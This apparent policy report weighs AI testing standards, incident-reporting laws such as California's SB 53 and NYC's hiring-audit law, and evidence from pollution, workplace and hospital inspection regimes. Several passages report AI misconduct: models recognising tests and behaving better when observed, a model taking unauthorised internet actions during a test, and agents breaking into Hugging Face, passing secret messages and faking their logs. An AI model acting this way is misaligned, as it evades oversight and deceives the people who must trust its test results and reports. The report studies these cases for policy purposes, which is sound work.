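Other measurements give very different numbers because they count different things. During its own behavioural audits, Anthropic examined the same model's internal workings. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. To interpret a score, a regulator would most need to know the direction and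 size of that effect.

Testers can't rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The International Network recommends reporting any awareness that a model expresses, and warns that silence does not rule it out. There is no accepted method for adjusting a score to account for awareness.

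Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes evaluations less valuable as evidence. This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of capability. A model that takes over a network during a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

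A bad result on such a test is still worth taking seriously. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to recreate the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thinks nothing is real.

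### What NIST and the EU have written so far

The main American document on running benchmark tests is AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft guideline in January. NIST said then that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". It took comments until 31 March but does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network still cited the initial draft in July.

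The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and has similar limits. It covers automated tests, mainly of what a model knows or can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of uplift, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. It also refers readers to other documents for much of what they need to test agents. These subjects matter most for the bills before Congress, so a regulator could adopt the guidance in full and still lack a way to test for several of the dangers in its statute.

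NIST also has a route to a full consensus standard. In 2025, it published an outline for a standard on AI testing, which it planned to develop and hand to a private-sector committee. It asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization".

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should involve, so developers have to work out much of the method themselves. The EU's code of practice for these developers adds that evaluations must be valid and reproducible, but two companies could meet those conditions with quite different tests.

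Article 55 also requires test protocols to be standardised and to reflect the state of the art, and these demands can conflict. A protocol becomes standardised when many laboratories have used it for long enough to agree on the details, and by then better methods may exist. A developer that used last year's standard cyber test could therefore be following a standardised protocol that is no longer state of the art.

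### Standardise now, or wait?

The best argument for waiting is that a bad standard could do more harm than none. If regulators had built a standard around AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, laboratories would have agreed that no model could take over The Last Ones. Developers could have relied on that result in court under a presumption of compliance. AISI warned that no single benchmark result "should be read as a precise measure of AI capability".

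Different uses may also need different tests. A hospital and a bank, for example, have good reason to test the same model differently. NIST's draft AI 200-2 takes this approach by helping organisations build their own evaluations, and it was open for comment until 6 October (NIST, 2026). The case for different tests is weaker for catastrophic risks, because an attack on the public could come through any customer and every regulator would want to know about the same few model abilities.

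Waiting to standardise tests also has drawbacks. Governments already act on test results, and readers can't compare those results unless laboratories report the same details. For example, Irregular's tests and AISI's gave quite different impressions of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a laboratory keeps full logs, researchers can rescore its old runs when they find a better method, but they can't recover details it didn't record.

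Record-keeping and reporting can therefore be standardised now. A rule could require every laboratory to state the settings in the table above, keep complete logs, report the number of runs and a margin of error, and check automated marking against human judgement. These practices apply to almost any test, so they won't become obsolete with the next model. FRONTIER's regulator could impose them on every licensed verifier without telling them which tests to use. Small laboratories might struggle with the cost, and the International Network says which practices they should put first is still an open question.

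Methods for testing cyber abilities are nearly ready to standardise, as long as an agency can keep changing the test networks and budgets. A numerical pass mark is also possible because the statistics are well understood, but someone would still have to choose the number and defend the link between a simulated break-in and real damage.

Tests of whether a model would deceive people or escape their control are not ready for a pass mark, because researchers cannot yet measure how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested. Until they can, a law that treated a good score as proof of safety would credit developers with safety they had not demonstrated. Congress could still require the tests and mandate an investigation after a bad result.

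## What have laws that already require AI testing produced?

Laws that require AI testing or reports on it have produced documents and some changes in what companies do, but there is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced harm. For example, an employer might post an audit of its hiring software and then replace the software because of the audit. That reduces harm only if fewer people then lose out on jobs because of their race or sex, which is much harder to measure.

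The laws differ in how much testing they require. New York City prescribes one statistical test for hiring tools. California mostly asks frontier developers to describe the testing they choose to do. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but it has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, so it has the longest record. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor test the tools each year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

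The test compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb and not the legal definition of discrimination.

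Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 could post that score and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be sued under another.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the first months of the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can calculate a rate of lawbreaking from these figures, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

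The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could lease the same software, with one interviewing whoever scores highest and the other giving the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight. Only the first would have to publish an audit, although a biased score could keep an applicant from getting either job.

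An employer with no posted audit might therefore use no such tool, might have decided that the rules don't cover its tool, or might have carried out an audit and not published the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs.

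Later, more thorough searches found few more audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours from July 2023 to late 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The city kept no public register that the researchers knew of, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

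The published audit results were mostly reassuring. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright's team collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have found reasons not to publish them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Missing data makes the results even less reassuring. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If they were all women, the selection rate for women would fall to 40 in 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing data, they found that the impact ratios of many audited tools could fall below 0.8. They also criticised audits that used "test data" instead of an employer's own records.

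The city did very little to enforce the law, at least in the first two years. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know whether a tool has scored them or whether the law covers that tool. Even those who suspected a problem had trouble reporting it. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

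In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. City officials had not consulted the city's technology office when they decided whether a company had complied.

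The department missed most of the possible violations even though the documents were public and the test was simple arithmetic. A federal regulator would find it far harder to check a frontier developer's safety case. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools.

Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the city's law on them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This could have helped or hurt applicants, since human recruiters discriminate too. The law does not require employers to publish selection rates for decisions that people make without software.

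Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether Local Law 144 was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Researchers would have needed to know which employers used the tools and how applicants from each group fared before and after the law, but this information is not collected under it.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models is closer to the bills in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services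 an assessment of the risks from their own use of their models (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

SB 53 contains no testing standard. It asks developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but prescribes no particular standards for those disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

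The law does give a company's own promises some legal force. A developer that fails to follow its published framework, or makes false statements about risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. SB 53 is therefore an early trial of turning voluntary commitments into law. But many developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so a published framework is weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything.

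Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

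The first big incident after SB 53 took effect came about six months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Legislators had this kind of event in mind when they wrote the reporting rule, but at the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

The difficulty is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and none occurred here. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

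- *Deception.* In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that this was arguable. It looks stronger now, because outside investigators later reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.
- *Outside a test designed to provoke it.* The models were taking a test, but it was meant to measure their hacking skills and not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. This condition is arguably met.
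- *Catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest condition to satisfy. The break-in caused little financial damage and no injuries, which is a long way from the mass casualties or $1 billion in losses that the law is concerned with.

A company has to answer all of these questions before it knows whether it must report, yet Arnold and Llerena point out that the purpose of a report is to give the government the information it needs to answer them. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is fair, since a state office that receives too many minor reports could miss a serious one, but the rule also excludes serious incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

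OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and let METR and Redwood Research investigate on its terms. According to Mission Local, their investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. SB 53 did not give the state an auditor who could examine what they left out.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test his claim now. Still, his critics had called the danger "science fiction", and some of OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for strengthening SB 53.

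**Lawsuits under older law.** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

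Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. States brought such claims long before frontier AI laws existed. To the extent that the case rests on them, it shows that a state can act against an AI company without a testing statute. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a court may take years to decide which safeguards were adequate, whereas a testing standard could specify them for developers in advance.

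### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Both laws share California's broad design but differ in the details shown in the table. The table's details come from Future of Privacy Forum and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS.

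| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional; developers disclose whether they used one | Optional; developers disclose whether they used one | Compulsory for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

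The shorter deadlines would not have helped in the Hugging Face case. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, so if OpenAI had no duty to report in California, it would have had none in New York or Illinois either. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 used a different definition, which did not require actual harm but also left out models that deceive their developers.

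Illinois is the state to watch on outside audits, because legislators in New York and California considered requiring them and then dropped the idea. New York's original bill included the requirement, which met fierce opposition. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. Matching existing practice makes these laws easier to pass and obey, but it also limits how much they can change what companies do.

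Colorado's AI Act covers more than frontier models. Its transparency and reporting duties were not due to start until June 2026, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warned that legislators might revise them. Even if the duties had started on schedule, the Act would have had only about five months to produce results by December.

### The European Union's unfinished rules

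The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws because Article 55 imposes a binding duty to evaluate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which is home to a frontier developer. It found that none of them outside the EU legally required the company that builds a model to evaluate it. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

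Many of those governments have instead set up bodies to study models. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, so a government can pay for good tests and still have no way to stop a dangerous release.

A code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It covers more dangers than the American laws do, and CSIS notes that the EU regime also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. But there are few results so far. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the Act would be enforced soon, and they expected the EU's AI Office to start receiving useful information then.

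The rules for high-risk uses are further behind. They cover AI systems whose mistakes could seriously affect someone's life, such as those that screen job applicants, and AI inside certain regulated products. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests are late. Companies would have struggled to meet the requirements without those standards.

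A federal law could run into the same problem. Congress can set a starting date quickly, but a standards committee may need years to agree on a test. If the date arrives first, the regulator must either enforce a vague duty or delay it. A delay leaves the public with a law that has no practical effect, but it also keeps companies from spending money on methods that might not meet the finished standards.

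Neither the EU nor California requires reports of near misses, and neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count, according to a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. The warning signs that OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in were of this kind, and neither regime would have collected them.

### Who bears the cost?

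Opponents of new laws commonly cite the cost of complying with these ones, but people on both sides often discuss that cost without giving figures. Arnold and Llerena, for example, call incident reporting "low-cost" but give no estimate. It is easier to tell from the design of each law who pays for compliance than how much they pay.

Most employers lease their hiring tools from specialist companies, which built the models and hold the training data, but New York City's Local Law 144 puts no duty on those companies. An employer must therefore pay for an audit of a product it did not make, and its auditor may not have access to the product's inner workings. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit supplied by the vendor will satisfy the law. An audit costs a small employer more per applicant than it costs a large one, because much of the work is the same whether 200 people apply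 or 200,000.

The state frontier laws protect smaller companies better. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a very large model but has modest revenue must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but only large developers must prepare safety frameworks and internal risk assessments. The same paperwork would take up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. In a hypothetical case where preparing the documents takes $2 million of staff time a year, that would be 0.2% of a $1 billion AI budget but 4% of a $50 million one.

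Some of the burden depends on when reports are due. Arnold and Llerena suggest replacing some reports tied to each release with periodic ones, and letting companies send a short notice during an emergency and a full account later. METR has argued that periodic reports save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

Low compliance costs can mean that a law has little effect on the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for its European customers. This is cheap because the company has already paid to build the model, but it means that European rules might produce more paperwork without changing the model. Iradukunda (2025), by contrast, argues that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a different model for each market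 would be too expensive for a developer. Complying would then cost more, but customers outside Europe would get a safer model too.

The two views are closer than they look, because Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models, where reducing the risk may eventually require changing the model. To find out which view is right, a regulator could ask developers what they changed in their models because of the code. If they usually changed nothing, the low cost of compliance would be a sign that the rules had little effect.

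### Are these laws too young to judge?

Defenders of SB 53 say that its critics expect too much too soon. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that policymakers face a dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for better laws. On this view, it is a "critical first step", and a shortage of results in its first year is unsurprising.

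Disclosure also leaves room to experiment. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and approvals before release. The law also directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, and Newsom's office says the law was designed to be updated this way.

Some of the missing evidence will come later. California will begin publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027, which should at least show how many reports the state receives. Audits in Illinois could show whether outside checks find problems that companies missed or concealed. A penalty case under SB 53 would test whether a company's published framework binds it.

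The defence is weaker for Local Law 144. Wright's team looked for audits only five months after the law took effect, when some employers were probably still searching for an auditor. But Gerchick's team found few more in the following year, and the Comptroller still found basic enforcement failures after two years. More time alone won't help outsiders identify which employers should have published an audit, because the law gives them no way to tell. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register, a standard format and a duty to preserve old audits, all of which a legislature could have required from the start.

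SB 53 has a similar problem. By the state's own reading, the law did not require a report of the most informative incident of its first year. Its supporters are right that nobody could expect it to reduce catastrophic harm in eleven months, since catastrophes are rare with or without a law, but producing evidence is a much easier goal. Legislators do not need more data to fix the law's definition of a reportable incident.

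## Have testing standards reduced harm in other industries?

Some testing regimes have measurably reduced harm. The best evidence is on factory pollution in India and workplace injuries in California, where independent inspectors checked the sites and regulators could impose real penalties. Schemes that let companies set their own goals and grade themselves have a weaker record.

Selection is a problem for most studies of such schemes, because a careful company may be more likely to seek a safety certificate and also less likely to have an accident, even if the certificate does nothing. Randomised studies deserve the most weight because the companies that face checks are picked at random rather than choosing to join.

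### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify firms that filed false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

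Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The rules changed four things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
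- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), with most readings just below it. The re-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

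The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), but the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over.

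The experiment's main weakness is that nobody can tell which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could have bribed a randomly assigned auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

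A few extremely dirty plants also account for part of the measured fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

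### Random workplace inspections in California

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections make them safer. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be "highly inaccurate".

California's safety regulator inspects some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injury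 rates and 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

Sources disagree about whether the study of workplace safety inspections was a randomised experiment. Levine (2012) told a House committee that his team had analysed the inspections "the way scientists analyze a clinical trial". But the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classes it as nonexperimental and rates its evidence "moderate".

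The reviewers object that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit, so the comparison group may have included firms they chose to skip. However, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

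Firms in both groups had to follow California's safety rules, so the study measures the effect of adding an inspection to an existing standard, not the effect of the standard itself. A legislature that wrote a good AI testing standard but paid for few checks, as New York City did with its hiring law, could miss this kind of benefit.

### Crash-test ratings and deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crash-tests cars and rates them from "good" to "poor". No law requires a carmaker to earn a good rating. The Institute compared its side-impact ratings with about ten years of real crashes. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were about 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight.

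Selection is a smaller problem here than in many observational studies, because everyone in the comparison had already been in a crash. But people who buy highly rated cars may also be more likely to wear seat belts, which could still affect the result. The result shows that the test measures something closely related to deaths, whereas AILuminate's launch results did not show a similar link between chatbot grades and harm. It doesn't show how many lives the ratings saved, because carmakers might have improved their designs anyway.

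Carmakers also learned to do well on particular tests. In 2012, the Institute added a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings, and only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the Institute tested.

### Safety certificates and hospital accreditation

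OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety. It required companies to have certain procedures but set no maximum injury rate, so Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, asked whether certified workplaces were safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes the data: records from some of the world's largest certification companies and injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

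BSI, a standards organisation that sells certification, cites the research as evidence that such systems improve safety. The research compared certified organisations with uncertified ones of similar size in the same industries. But companies chose whether to seek certification, and those that did may already have been improving.

Whether certification itself makes companies safer matters more to a regulator than to a customer. A customer can use a certificate to find a safe supplier even if certification did not make that supplier safer. But if a regulator made certification compulsory, it would bring in companies with no interest in safety, and certification might improve their safety much less.

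Most American hospitals pay a private organisation, such as the Joint Commission, to accredit them, while others rely on inspections by a state agency. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) summarises a study by Lam and colleagues that used Medicare records to compare patient outcomes in the two groups. The study covered 4,400 hospitals and about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over.

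Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, according to Healthcare Dive. For surgical patients, the death rate was 2.4% at both. Crist reported that accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, but patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals.

The main weakness is again selection, which here probably makes accreditation look better than it is. Ashish Jha, one of the study's researchers, pointed out that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (KFF Health News, *Benefit Of Multimillion-Dollar Industry That Accredits Hospitals Called Into Question In Study*). Those hospitals would probably do better even without accreditation, yet the differences were small.

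Pellegrini (2019), writing for the American College of Surgeons, replied that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of the research, reported that 15 studies found a benefit to patients' clinical outcomes and five did not.

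These counts are less persuasive than they look, because a well-run hospital may both meet accreditation standards and keep more patients alive even if accreditation itself has no effect. Many studies that share this problem can all be wrong in the same direction. The study by Lam and colleagues has a different limitation, which is that every hospital in it faced outside inspection. Its results suggest that the choice between a private accreditor and a state inspector made little difference to patients, but they don't show that inspections are useless.

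Hospitals may also do better while inspectors are present. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (AHRQ PSNet, 2018) describes a study by Barnett, Olenski and Jena, who found slightly lower death rates among patients admitted during inspection weeks than among those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The visits were unannounced, but staff knew about them once the inspectors arrived.

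### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association responded to falling public trust by creating Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as frontier AI developers do with their safety frameworks.

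In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that companies reported to the federal government and giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Members of the industry's self-regulation program polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business and improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report progress that its membership had not caused.

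The evidence that Responsible Care made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox used a method that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, which made any effect of membership hard to detect.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for selection more directly. A company might join because regulators were pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, but that pressure would not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. They used such differences to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Among 2,735 plants, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to that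 of similar plants, after adjusting for plant size.

The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

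The difference may exist because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary AI standards may work better against the theft of a developer's models than against harms that fall mainly on the public.

Responsible Care began requiring members to get outside certification in 2005, but there is no clear evidence that this helped. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they suggest that adding an outside auditor is not enough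 to fix a weak scheme.

The industry's own figures look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports a 24% fall since 2017 in members' "Tier 1" process safety events, the most serious category. The figures don't include companies outside the programme, so they can't show how much of the fall would have happened without it.

Companies may have gained from Responsible Care even if the public did not. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others in the industry after the programme began. An AI industry body could similarly protect its members' reputations without making their models safer.

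### How selection can look like an effect

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protections against cyberattacks, such as firewalls and up-to-date software. The government promotes it by saying that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The protections do block some common attacks, so they probably account for part of the difference. But organisations that choose to get certified may already be more careful about security, which could produce a large difference by itself.

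Suppose there are 10,000 companies and half of them are careful about security. Each year, 1% of the careful companies and 9% of the careless ones make a claim. A certificate doesn't affect these rates, but careful companies are more likely to get one.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Not certified | 4,100 | 4,900 | 482 | 5.4% |

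Certified companies make about 66% fewer claims per company in this example, even though the certificate does nothing to reduce claims. A wider gap between careful and careless companies could raise the figure to 92%. Comparing AI developers that signed the accord with those that did not would have the same problem, because the signatories already had larger safety teams than most other companies.

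### Products that passed the test and stayed dangerous

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

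The cars had passed a detailed, standardised laboratory test that different laboratories could repeat with the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed it, because the cars would have passed those too.

Volkswagen's engineers designed software to recognise emissions tests and cheat on them. An AI model may also learn to recognise tests, which is called evaluation awareness, but without anyone at the company intending it. Punishing dishonest companies would therefore deal with only part of the problem in AI.

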